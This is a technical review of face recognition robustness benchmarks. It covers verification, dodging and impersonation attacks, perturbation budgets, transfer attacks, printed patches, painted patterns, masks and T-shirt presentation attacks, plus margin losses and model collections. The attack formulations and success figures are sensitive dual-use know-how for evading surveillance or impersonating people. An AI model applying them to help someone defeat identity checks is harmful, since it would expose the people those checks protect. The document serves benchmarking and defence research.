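# Benchmarks of face recognition robustness and the shared model collections they rest on

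## How a face recognition model decides, and what an attack changes

Face recognition identifies people, or confirms who they are, from images of their faces. Phones, payment services and border gates use it to check that a person is who they claim to be, and surveillance systems use it to identify people in camera footage. Current systems use deep neural networks, which make very few mistakes on ordinary test photographs but are easy to mislead on purpose. An attacker can make a network reject the right person or accept the wrong one by changing the pixels of a photograph slightly, often too slightly for a human viewer to notice. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. A robustness benchmark compares many models by measuring how easily an attacker can produce adversarial examples for each one.

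Most of these benchmarks deal with verification, which is deciding whether two images show the same person. Identification, which is searching for one face in a gallery of many people, uses the same networks. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) covers 15 ordinary models, nine defended ones and two commercial services. It uses verification because verification has a standard test protocol for comparing algorithms.

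### From photograph to decision

A verification system first runs a detector, itself a neural network, which returns a box around the face and the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software rotates, scales and shifts the photograph until the landmarks line up with the fixed points of a template, then cuts out a square. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses a square of 112 × 112 pixels, as do Yang and colleagues. The earlier *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used a tight crop of the face and corrected only for scale and position.

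The network turns the crop into an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers in FaceNet and 512 in ArcFace. Each vector is scaled to length one, so all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people farther apart. Many recent models use a margin loss, which requires extra angular separation between identities.

For two images x1 and x2 and a model f, the squared distance between the embeddings is

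D(x1, x2) = ||f(x1) − f(x2)||²

In words: subtract one list from the other, square each difference, add up the squares. Since both arrows have length one, multiplying out the square gives 1 + 1 − 2 f(x1)·f(x2), and the dot product of two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. So

D = 2 − 2 cos θ

and D runs from 0 for identical embeddings, through 2 for embeddings at right angles, to 4 for opposite ones. Some papers use the distance and call a pair the same person when D is below a threshold. Others, such as Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, use the dot product and call it the same person when the value is above one. The rule is the same.

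Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the photograph on file has the embedding (1, 0), and a new photograph has (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8 and their distance is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.8. A photograph of a stranger has the embedding (0.28, 0.96), so its cosine with the photograph on file is 0.28 and its distance is 1.44. With a distance threshold of 1.1, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.45, the system accepts the new photograph and rejects the stranger's.

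The threshold of 1.1 comes from Schroff and colleagues, who noted that it would classify every pair in one of their illustrations correctly. Yang and colleagues computed thresholds between 1.083 and 1.683 for the 15 ordinary models in their benchmark, equivalent to cosines between 0.46 and 0.16, so one of these models would accept a pair at distance 1.3 and another would reject it.

Cropping and aligning a photograph before the model processes it can greatly change the result of an attack. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines methods that people use to alter their own photographs before posting them, so that recognition systems fail to match them. Most published evaluations of these methods resized the whole photograph, or a rough box around the face, and never aligned it. The paper tested photographs altered by a standard attack that was computed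 on models other than the one under test. When the whole photograph was resized, 54.8% escaped recognition, compared with 24.4% of the same files when the face was detected, aligned and cropped. The drop came mainly from resampling, since cropping itself lowered the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points. Resizing reduces 256 pixels to 112, while the aligned crop reduces about 199 to 112, so the face is 1.28 times as large in the model's input and the attack's pattern no longer matches the pixel grid it was computed for. Moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel, with everything else fixed, lowered the success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points on one model.

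### Mistakes and attacks

A system of this kind can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is a pair of different people that it takes for one person, and a false reject is a pair of photographs of one person that it takes for two people. Schroff and colleagues define the false accept rate at a threshold d as

FAR(d) = (different-person pairs with D ≤ d) / (all different-person pairs)

and the false reject rate is the corresponding share of same-person pairs with D above d. A looser threshold gives fewer false rejects and more false accepts. Yang and colleagues settled the matter by taking, for each model, the value that performed best on one standard test set.

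An attacker produces these mistakes deliberately. In dodging, the attacker starts from two photographs of one person and alters the first, x, until the system no longer matches it to the second, the reference image r. Somebody who wants to evade surveillance would do this. In impersonation the two photographs show different people, and the attacker alters x until the system accepts it as the person in r, for instance to pass a face login. Benchmarks usually alter only one image of the pair. Written as optimisation problems, the attacks differ in one word:

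- dodging: find the x′ that maximises D(x′, r), subject to ||x′ − x|| ≤ ε
- impersonation: find the x′ that minimises D(x′, r), subject to ||x′ − x|| ≤ ε

In the example above, the threshold is 63 degrees. A dodging attack has to move the new photograph's embedding from 37 degrees away from the one on file to more than 63. An impersonation attack has to move the stranger's embedding from 74 degrees away to less than 63.

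### How large a change the test allows

The condition on x′ − x makes the problem interesting, since without it anyone could dodge a recognition system by submitting a blank picture. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. A colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values (three per pixel), each between 0 and 255.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8 lets the attacker change each of the 37,632 values by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. In papers that scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, the same budget is 8/255.

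The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It grows with image size, and models take inputs of different sizes, so Yang and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of values to get a root-mean-square change per value. With a budget of 4 in this unit, an attacker may change every value by 4, a quarter of them by 8, or one in a hundred by 40. An ℓ2 budget therefore allows a few strong marks, while an ℓ∞ budget limits the attacker to a faint pattern over the whole face, so ε values in the two norms are not comparable.

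### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, so they can compute the gradient of D with respect to every pixel value. The gradient gives the direction to move each value to change the distance fastest. The attack takes a small step in that direction, reduces the total change to the budget if it has gone over, and repeats. According to Zhang and Sun, attacks usually take between 20 and 200 steps.

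Attackers of a commercial service don't have its model's weights. They can instead use a transfer attack, in which they compute the altered image on a surrogate model whose weights they have, then submit it to the target, hoping it will mislead that model too. Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 ordinary models in turn as the surrogate and tested the images on all the others.

The most common score is the attack success rate, the share of test pairs on which the model's decision is wrong after the attack. Yang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong decision, including those the model would have made without the attack. These errors add little to the rate for a model that errs on 0.5% of clean pairs, but a good deal for one that errs on 15%.

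A success rate also applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran a single transfer attack at six ℓ∞ budgets, scoring it on resized whole photographs, and its success rate rose from 3.2% at 8/255 to 59.6% at 16/255 and 96.3% at 32/255. Two models compared at 8/255, or at 32/255, would show hardly any difference, however much they differed at budgets in between.

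Measuring the minimum perturbation avoids having to choose a budget. For each pair, Yang and colleagues look for a change that reverses the decision, then narrow down its size with ten rounds of binary search. They report the median size over all pairs. The same data also give the success rate at any budget, which is the share of pairs whose minimum lies below it.

Both scores depend on the strength of the attack. Zhang and Sun define robustness as the probability that no image within the budget changes the decision, but computing that probability exactly is intractable for networks of this size. An attack can fail even when an image within the budget would change the decision. The measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on what a better attack could achieve, and the measured minimum perturbation is an upper limit on the true minimum.

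Definitions also differ between related literatures. In work on protecting one's own photographs, the attack serves as the protection, and the altered photograph is usually compared with its unaltered original, so the distance between them starts at zero. Parlayıcı and colleagues do this in their main results and also count a photograph as protected when the detector finds no face in it. Yang and colleagues' dodging tests compare different photographs of one person, which are already some distance apart before the attack.

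### The test sets

Nearly everyone tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which Huang, Ramesh and colleagues introduced in a 2007 technical report of the same name. They took news photographs from the web and kept only faces that an automatic detector had found, so the set has few side views and few pictures in very dark or harsh light. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of pictures, and in half of the pairs both pictures show the same person. Each of the other sets makes the task harder in a particular way. The sizes below come from Deng and colleagues.

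| Test set | People | Images or videos | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 5,749 | 13,233 | news photographs, mostly near-frontal |
| YouTube Faces (YTF) | 1,595 | 3,425 videos | video |
| CFP-FP | 500 | 7,000 | frontal views against profiles |
| CPLFW | 5,749 | 11,652 | LFW identities, larger differences in pose |
| CALFW | 5,749 | 12,174 | LFW identities, larger differences in age |
| AgeDB-30 | 568 | 16,488 | differences in age |
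| MegaFace | 530 to search for | 1 million to search in | scale |

YTF has 5,000 pairs of videos, and Yang and colleagues used one frame from the middle part of each video. MegaFace was originally a search test with a gallery of 690,000 people, and they drew 6,000 pairs from it at random. It contains many wrong labels. When Deng and colleagues cleaned it by hand, the share of faces their best model identified correctly rose from 81.03% to 98.35%.

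Models have almost no room left to improve on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Deng and colleagues report 99.82% accuracy, or about eleven wrong decisions in 6,000, and the dataset's home page lists seven same-person pairs whose labels are wrong (though its text gives the number as six). The same model has more room to improve on the harder sets, with 95.45% on CALFW and 92.08% on CPLFW. Scores have not changed much since. The privacy-preserving system in *DecoyFace* (2026) scores 99.77% on LFW, 95.63% on CALFW and 91.15% on CPLFW.

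LFW has another weakness that matters for impersonation. Its different-person pairs are random strangers, and almost all of them are easy to tell apart, according to the creators of a harder variant described on the Labeled Faces in the Wild page. A real impostor might well choose a victim who looks similar, and would then start closer to a match than the benchmark's pairs do.

### Why accuracy on clean pairs says little about altered ones

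Accuracy is an average over unaltered photographs. An attacker needs only one small alteration of one photograph that makes the model fail, and has 37,632 pixel values to adjust. A small change η moves the distance by roughly g·η, where g is the gradient of the distance with respect to those values. Random noise that shifts every value up or down by ε mostly cancels out in that sum, and its typical effect is ε times the ℓ2 norm of g. An attacker who picks each sign to match the gradient gets ε times the sum of the absolute values of g, which can be up to √37,632, or about 194, times as much. A model can therefore tolerate camera noise of a given size on every pair in LFW and still fail against a chosen pattern of the same size.

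The 15 ordinary models that Yang and colleagues tested score between 98.2% and 99.7% on clean LFW pairs. Under an iterative white-box attack with the ℓ∞ norm, the median change that was enough for dodging ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 steps out of 255 across the models, and the median for impersonation ranged from 0.77 to 1.41. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so the smallest of these changes would have to survive rounding. Yang and colleagues call impersonation generally harder than dodging, but it took a smaller median change on 14 of the 15 models.

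Accuracy also doesn't rank the models by robustness. ArcFace and the lightweight network ShuffleNetV1 both score 99.5% on clean pairs, but the median change needed for impersonation was 1.20 for ArcFace and 0.77 for ShuffleNetV1. The widest gap came from adversarial training, in which a model learns from images attacked during training. It lowered the clean LFW accuracy of one of Yang and colleagues' models to 91.3% but raised the median change needed for dodging to 10.34, about six times the best figure among the ordinary models.

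## Choosing the attacker and the type of alteration

A model that withstands one attacker can fail almost completely against another, so a claim of robustness should specify the attacker. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked one face classifier in several ways, using the same 100 photographs each time. Faint noise over the whole image, computed without access to the classifier, made it fail on 87 photographs. Patterned stickers on the cheeks and forehead, also computed without access, made it fail on none, but stickers computed using the classifier's weights made it fail on 94.

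### The four choices in FACESEC

FACESEC is a framework for running such tests. It defines an attacker by four choices:

- **Perturbation type:** which part of the image the attacker alters, and how finely.
- **Knowledge:** whether the attacker knows the model's training data, its architecture, both or neither.
- **Goal:** dodging or impersonation.
- **Capability:** whether the attacker computes a new alteration for every photograph or one for a whole batch.

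All of the attacks have the form

x′ = x + M·δ

where δ is the alteration and M is a stencil, equal to 1 at pixels the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere. Tong and colleagues used four versions.

The noise attack can change pixels anywhere in the image, altering each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. It takes 40 gradient steps. The paper's tables list it as PGD, for projected gradient descent.

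The other three attacks change only the pixels inside an object, but those pixels can take any colour. Each attack runs for 200 steps. One fills a pair of eyeglass frames, and another fills rectangular stickers on the cheeks and forehead that cover about 20% of the image. The third colours a face mask with a grid of 16 × 8 cells, so the attacker chooses only 128 colours. The grid is coarse because cloth cannot hold detail as fine as a pixel. The software enlarges the grid to 160 × 80 pixels, in an image of 224 × 224, and bends its two halves to fit the face.

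Tong and colleagues call the glasses, stickers and masks "physically realizable", meaning that someone could print and wear them. They did not print any, and got all the results in the paper by drawing the objects onto image files.

For a shared alteration, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises the smallest distance in the batch:

max over δ of min over i of D(xᵢ + M·δ, rᵢ)

Each step thus works on whichever photograph the attack is currently handling worst. A batch of one gives the ordinary attack.

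The attacker's level of knowledge determines which model they use to compute the alteration. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture combines surrogate models built on the four other architectures in the study. One who doesn't know the training data trains a surrogate on different photographs. An attacker with full knowledge uses the target itself. If learning the architecture raises the attacker's success rate more than learning the training data does, then keeping the architecture secret protects the target more.

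### The systems and the results

The study covers five public models. VGGFace and a public version of FaceNet were trained on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of someone else. The other three, ArcFace18, ArcFace50 and ArcFace101, are networks of increasing depth, all trained with the ArcFace margin loss on the same dataset, MS-Celeb-1M.

Tong and colleagues tested each model in an open-set and a closed-set form. The open-set form does ordinary verification, which also works for people who were not in the training data. They tested it on 100 frontal photographs from LFW, each paired with a second photograph of the same person, with the threshold set at a false accept rate of 0.001. The closed-set form classifies each photograph as one of 100 people it learned in training, and they tested it on one photograph per person. Every success rate was therefore measured on 100 photographs,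 so a measured 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

The table gives the success of dodging attacks on the closed-set systems, averaged here over the five.

| Attack | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (PGD) | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
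| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the architecture helped the attacker more than knowing the training data in 19 of the 20 combinations of system and attack. The exception was noise against ArcFace50, where the attacker who knew only the architecture succeeded on 81% of photographs and the attacker who knew only the training data succeeded on 90%. With stickers against FaceNet, the attacker who knew only the architecture succeeded on 92% and the attacker who knew only the training data on 1%.

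The design exaggerates this gap, though. An attacker who didn't know the training data still trained on other photographs of the same 100 people, from the same source, so knowing the actual training data would have added little. Each closed-set system started from the weights of the matching public model. If the surrogates did too, an attacker who "knew the architecture" also had the target's starting weights.

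A test on open-set systems avoids both problems. Tong and colleagues trained a second FaceNet on a different dataset and used it as the surrogate for noise attacks on the first. These attacks succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 55% for surrogates that differed in both architecture and data. Noise attacks transferred about half the time among the three ArcFace models, which share training data but differ in depth. Architecture does seem to matter more than training data, but the closed-set figures are a poor guide to how much more.

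The paper also concludes that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. For an attacker with no knowledge, it gives figures for two systems:

| Attack | VGGFace, closed | VGGFace, open | FaceNet, closed | FaceNet, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (PGD) | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Eyeglass frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

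The conclusion holds for worn objects, but noise was more effective against the closed-set form of both systems. The attacker's task also differs between the two forms. Dodging a closed-set classifier requires making one of 99 other people the best match, while dodging an open-set system only requires pushing the similarity below a threshold, which is strict at a false accept rate of 0.001. Part of the difference may come from the threshold rather than the model.

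The claim that ArcFace tends to be more robust also holds only for some attacks. When the attacker knew the architecture, eyeglass frames defeated the closed-set ArcFace101 on 26% of photographs, against 70% for VGGFace and 90% for FaceNet. Noise computed with no knowledge of the target model reversed the order, succeeding on 81% to 87% of photographs against the ArcFace models and 40% against VGGFace. The surrogates probably explain part of this reversal, since an attack on one ArcFace model used the other two, while VGGFace had no similar model in the set. The ArcFace models also differ from VGGFace and FaceNet in loss, architecture and training data, so the effect of the loss can't be isolated from this comparison.

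Impersonation was far harder when the attacker had no knowledge of the model. Worn objects made the closed-set systems name the chosen victim in 50% to 100% of cases with full knowledge, but in 0% to 2% with none. Noise succeeded in 11% to 23% of cases with no knowledge.

Using the same alteration on many photographs weakened most attacks on the closed-set systems. In batches of 20, when the attacker had full knowledge, masks succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 20% for eyeglass frames, 14% for stickers and 10% for noise. Each rate is based on only five alterations per system, because 100 photographs make five batches of 20. The tables may also contain errors. The mask results for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical at all four batch sizes, and the rate for stickers on the open-set ArcFace50 falls from 100% at a batch size of ten to 0% at 20, while the neighbouring models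 stay above 96%.

### A defence that fits one kind of object

Choosing the wrong attacker can also make a defence look better than it is. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) proposed a form of adversarial training called DOA, for "defense against occlusion attacks". During training, an attack searches for a damaging place to put a rectangle on the image, then fills it with the most harmful pixels it can find. DOA had protected VGGFace well against adversarial eyeglass frames.

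In FACESEC, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, Tong and colleagues retrained all five closed-set systems this way. The retrained VGGFace classified more than 70% of photographs correctly under eyeglass and sticker attacks, but mask attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on it and every other retrained system except FaceNet. FaceNet's failure rate against masks fell from 100% to 24%, though the defence helped it much less against glasses and stickers. The retrained VGGFace would therefore have passed a benchmark that used only eyeglass frames, and the retrained FaceNet one that used only masks.

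### Bounded noise or worn objects

Yang and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark because, they argue, a patch's position, shape and scale all affect the outcome, which makes a large comparison unfair. Bounded noise has one setting, the budget, which applies in the same way to every model.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for the objection. It tested a grey patch on the forehead, trimmed from different sides. Trimming the top hardly changed the patch's effect, but removing the strip next to the eyebrows almost eliminated it. A benchmark that placed the patch slightly higher would have made the model look much safer. FACESEC has this problem too. Its stickers and masks differ in position, area and fineness of pattern, so the higher success of masks can't be attributed to any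 one of these.

The argument for worn objects is that they are closer to what attackers can do. Somebody standing in front of a camera can wear glasses but can't open the image file and add 8 steps to a chosen pixel. Noise is a direct threat only where the attacker supplies the file, for example by uploading a photograph to an online service. At a gate or on a street, an attack's success under noise shows how sensitive the model is, but that sensitivity may not predict failure against a printed object. In FACESEC, for example, VGGFace had the lowest failure rate of the five closed-set systems under noise computed with no knowledge and the highest under eyeglass frames.

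Simulation can partly answer the fairness objection. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) criticises the usual procedure, in which researchers print a patch, ask a few volunteers to wear it and test it in one setting. The paper replaces the volunteers with a three-dimensional face model, so that every recognition model is tested on the same patch under the same rendered conditions. This makes the test repeatable, but researchers still have to choose the patch. Researchers have also built physical effects into the attack itself. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes one such method, PadvFace, which models colour fringing, bent stickers and changes in light.

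Simulation usually favours the attacker because it leaves out printing errors and awkward viewing angles. Wu and colleagues therefore treat robustness in a digital test as a lower bound on robustness to the real object. This bound holds only if the simulated attack is close to the best available.

### What happens when someone wears the object

Printing can remove most of an attack's effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports a test on object detectors rather than face recognition models. A patch added to the image file lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. The same patch, printed and photographed, lowered it only to 0.90. Printing alone changed the colour of more than 99% of the patch's pixels.

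Tests on faces found a loss of similar size. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted computed patterns of stripes and chevrons on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances. They measured how often ten models still matched each person to themselves.

| Pattern on the face | Simulated with an image generator | Painted on real faces |
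|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best stripes in realistic colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Best pattern overall | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but badly overstated their strength. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the simulation generally keeps the order of the models as well, but the results for the strongest pattern support this less well. IResNet100, a 100-layer network, had the third-lowest score of the ten models in simulation (11.7%) and the second-highest on real faces (95.0%). The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.38. Some of the reordering is noise, because the best five models on real faces are within seven percentage points of one another, but anyone using simulated results to choose a model should be cautious.

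The photographs were also easy to recognise, because each person's were all taken on a single day in even light. The researchers fitted the thresholds to unpainted photographs from the same session. Several participants reported that Face ID, the face unlock on Apple's phones, failed while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use stricter thresholds, which would make dodging easier.

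The forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues tested did better. Ten people wore it in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace, the model used to compute the patch, misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to compute it, did so in 92% to 99%. Much of the FaceNet result may not depend on the computed pattern. In the digital version of the test on LFW, a plain grey rectangle succeeded on 16% of pairs against FaceNet and a piece of another person's forehead on 68%, compared with 86% for the computed patch. Against ArcFace, the same two controls succeeded on only 2% and 6%, and the computed patch on 81%. The volunteers did not wear a plain patch, so the physical test has no such baseline. Any patch benchmark needs one to separate errors caused by covering part of the face from errors caused by the attack.

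In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera whose model they could not inspect. Five volunteers held a phone displaying a pattern near the mouth. The best method stopped the camera from recognising them in 56% of trials, and three earlier methods did so in 24% to 28%. A blank screen or a random pattern did not stop recognition. The same methods had differed much less on Face++, an online recognition service, where their average similarity scores ranged from 0.755 to 0.804. Methods that differ little on one system can therefore differ twofold on another, although five volunteers is a small sample.

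Which attacks work also depends on the camera's sensor. Near-infrared cameras supply their own invisible light and record no colour, so patterns made for ordinary cameras mostly fail on them. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) used infrared-absorbing ink that people can't see. Their attack succeeded 82% of the time on average in physical tests, against 64% for an earlier method. A benchmark that uses only colour photographs doesn't measure robustness to this attack.

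Some attackers don't need a computed pattern. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,608 photographs of people wearing one of 100 T-shirts printed with somebody else's face. The concern is that someone could use such a shirt to attack an automated border gate. Three face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time. They usually found the wearer's own face too, but only about 8% of the time when the wearer covered it with their hands. In earlier work, two recognition systems accepted about 99% of these attacks as the person on the shirt.

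That 99% is not a robustness score in FACESEC's sense, because the printed face does belong to the person on file and the model has matched it correctly. An accurate model will do this more reliably than a poor one. The system lacks a check that the face belongs to a living person in front of the camera, and such checks have their own tests and standards. Ibsen and colleagues caught the shirt attacks without changing the recognition model, by measuring how far the detected face lay below the top of the detected body. On their data, this completely separated attacks from genuine attempts.

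### Matching the attacker to the use

The table below pairs common uses with an attacker worth testing, as a judgement from the evidence above. For every use, an attacker with full access to the model is also worth testing as the worst case, because weights can leak and many products start from public weights. Printed faces, including those on T-shirts, belong in a separate test of the whole system.

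| Use | Goal | Alteration to test | What the attacker has | Conditions to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlock | Impersonation | A worn object made for one attacker and one victim | Photographs of the victim, no access to the model | The phone's own sensor, infrared included, and a strict threshold |
| Border gate | Impersonation | Glasses or another accessory that a guard would not question | The passport photograph, no access to the model | Frontal pose, even light, the gate's own camera |
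| Surveillance | Dodging | One worn item or painted pattern, kept on across many frames | Public surrogate models, no control over the camera | Several angles, distances and kinds of light, with a plain patch as baseline |
| Photograph uploaded to a service | Either | Faint noise over the whole image | Public surrogate models and control of the file | The service's own resizing, alignment and cropping |

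## Assembling the models: architectures, training losses and where the weights come from

Each model that a benchmark attacks combines a backbone (the network that computes the embedding), a training loss and a training set, any of which could affect how easily an attacker misleads the model. Benchmarks often name models after their losses, so SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace in a results table refer to formulas used only during training.

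### One formula for four losses

Most face recognition models learn by classifying each training photograph as one of the people in the training set. An extra layer after the embedding holds one vector Wⱼ for each person j, and that person's score is the dot product of Wⱼ with the embedding x, plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The softmax loss is minus the logarithm of the correct person's probability.

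This loss doesn't quite fit verification. A score depends on the lengths of Wⱼ and x as well as on the angle θⱼ between them, whereas verification compares angles only. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, therefore dropped the constants and fixed every Wⱼ at length one, which leaves a score of ‖x‖ cos θⱼ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, also fixed the length of x, at a number s. If θ is the angle to the right person's vector, the loss becomes

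L = −log [ e^(s·ψ(θ)) / ( e^(s·ψ(θ)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where the sum runs over everyone else in the training set and ψ(θ) is, for now, just cos θ.

The scale s is needed because a cosine can't exceed one. With s = 1 and a training set of 85,000 people, even an embedding that points exactly at its own person's vector and at right angles to all the others would give the right person a probability of only 0.003%. Wang and colleagues derived a minimum for s, which is about 16 for a probability of 99% with 85,000 people. In practice they used 64, as did Deng and colleagues for ArcFace.

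With ψ(θ) = cos θ, the loss is close to zero as soon as a photograph is clearly nearer to its own person's vector than to any other. That is enough to classify the people in the training set, but it leaves little space between them, and verification has to work on people the model has never seen. Margin losses replace cos θ with something smaller, so the photograph must move closer to its own vector to reach the same loss. Deng and colleagues write all of them as

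ψ(θ) = cos(m₁θ + m₂) − m₃

SphereFace multiplies the angle by m₁, ArcFace adds m₂ to the angle, and CosFace subtracts m₃ from the cosine. Plain softmax has m₁ = 1 and m₂ = m₃ = 0.

Suppose a photograph's embedding lies 60° from its own person's vector and 75° from the nearest other person's vector. The table gives ψ(60°) before scaling, using the margin from each original paper. The last column gives the largest angle the embedding could make with its own person's vector and still score as high for that person as for the person at 75°.

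| Loss | ψ(θ) | Margin m | ψ(60°) | Largest angle that still wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with fixed lengths | cos θ | none | 0.50 | 75° |
| CosFace | cos θ − m | 0.35 | 0.15 | 52.5° |
| ArcFace | cos(θ + m) | 0.5 radians (28.6°) | 0.02 | 46.4° |
| SphereFace | (−1)ᵏ cos(mθ) − 2k | 4 | −1.50 | 18.75° |

Plain softmax already classifies this photograph correctly. With s = 64 and only one competing identity, its loss is about 0.0000002, so training would barely move the photograph's embedding. The loss is 7.0 with CosFace and 15.1 with ArcFace, so training with either would keep moving the embedding towards the correct identity.

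SphereFace needs the extra k because cos(4θ) does not keep falling as the angle θ grows. At 90° it is cos 360° = 1, the same as for a perfect match. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the range from 0° to 180° into four pieces of 45°, numbered k = 0 to 3. They reversed the sign of the cosine where k is odd and subtracted 2k in each piece, so the resulting function ψ falls steadily from 1 to −7. For example, an angle of 60° lies in the piece with k = 1, and cos 240° = −0.5, so ψ = −(−0.5) − 2 = −1.5.

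That value makes SphereFace look far stricter than it was in practice. Training with m = 4 was unstable, so the original procedure added the ordinary softmax loss, which according to Deng and colleagues came to dominate. They computed the loss directly from the angle, which allows margins that aren't whole numbers, and found that m = 1.35 performed about as well as the original without the instability. At 60° this gives cos 81° = 0.16, almost the same as CosFace.

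The losses also differ in the angles at which they impose the largest margin. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *SphereFace Revived*, compare them by the gap cos θ − ψ(θ), which must be positive for a margin to exist. For CosFace the gap is 0.35 at every angle. For ArcFace it is 0.12 at 0°, rises to 0.49 near 76°, and turns negative beyond about 166°. The negative gap has no practical effect, because angles to the right vector fall from near 90° to near 30° during training. SphereFace has no gap at 0°. The paper also proposes SphereFace-R, which multiplies the angle exactly instead of approximating the multiplication at large angles.

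### Triplet loss and adaptive margins

FaceNet takes a different route and has no vectors Wⱼ. For a reference photograph a, another photograph p of the same person and a photograph n of someone else, its triplet loss uses the squared distance D:

L = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

The triplet loss is zero once the stranger is farther away than the matching photograph by at least α. In the two-number example from the first section, the matching photograph was at distance 0.40 and the stranger at 1.44, so with α = 0.2 that triplet adds nothing to the loss. A stranger at 0.50 would give a loss of 0.10. Most triplets in a large training set are easy, and the number of possible triplets grows very quickly with the size of the set, so much of the work is finding hard ones. Classification losses avoid this search because they compare every photograph with every Wⱼ at each step.

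Newer losses often vary the margin from one photograph to another. AdaFace, a 2022 loss used to train several models in current collections, adapts the margin to image quality, which it estimates from the length of the embedding before normalisation. This is meant to avoid giving too much weight during training to faces that are too blurred to identify. CurricularFace instead changes the weight of easy and hard examples as training goes on.

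### What remains after training

Developers discard the layer of vectors Wⱼ after training because it is useless for verifying people outside the training set. Deng and colleagues keep only the embedding network, a file of 160 megabytes for a 50-layer backbone and 250 megabytes for a 100-layer one. The discarded layer can be as large as the rest of the model. Deng and colleagues' training set MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, has 85,000 people, so the layer has 85,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or 43.5 million parameters. That is about as many as the 43.57 million in the 50-layer backbone that Yang and colleagues used for several models in RobFR.

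A benchmark can compare models trained in very different ways, such as ArcFace and FaceNet, because each takes an image and returns an embedding. The attacker needs only the distance between embeddings and its gradient. Attack software written for ordinary image classifiers often relies on class scores, which embedding models don't output, so Yang and colleagues had to rewrite one such attack, Carlini and Wagner's, in terms of distance and threshold.

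Some details of input preparation do carry over from training. CosFace used crops of 112 × 96 pixels and ArcFace 112 × 112. SphereFace and CosFace represent a face by concatenating the embeddings of the photograph and its mirror image, whereas ArcFace uses a single crop. An attack on the concatenated embedding has to mislead the model on the mirror image as well, so the same weights could appear more or less robust depending on the procedure. A benchmark should apply one rule for mirror images and state it. After alignment, Yang and colleagues left any further resizing and pixel scaling to each model's own code.

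Parameter counts can be misleading. The public SphereFace and CosFace checkpoints are listed with the same backbone, Sphere20, but with 28.08 and 22.67 million parameters. The difference of 5.41 million matches the size of a layer with one vector for each of the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues trained SphereFace. The SphereFace count therefore probably includes this layer, which isn't used for verification.

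### The models in RobFR

RobFR is a software library as well as a set of results. It has four modules: Datasets, FR Models, Attacks & Defenses, and Evaluations. Each has its own interface, so a researcher can add a model without changing the attacks. Four of the 15 undefended models are public checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues trained the other 11.

| Model | Backbone | Loss | Parameters (millions) | LFW accuracy |
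|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (public) | InceptionResNet | Triplet | 27.91 | 99.2% |
| SphereFace (public) | Sphere20 | SphereFace | 28.08 | 98.2% |
| CosFace (public) | Sphere20 | CosFace | 22.67 | 98.7% |
| ArcFace (public) | IR-SE50 | ArcFace | 43.80 | 99.5% |
| MobileFace | MobileFaceNet | CosFace | 1.20 | 99.5% |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | CosFace | 3.75 | 99.4% |
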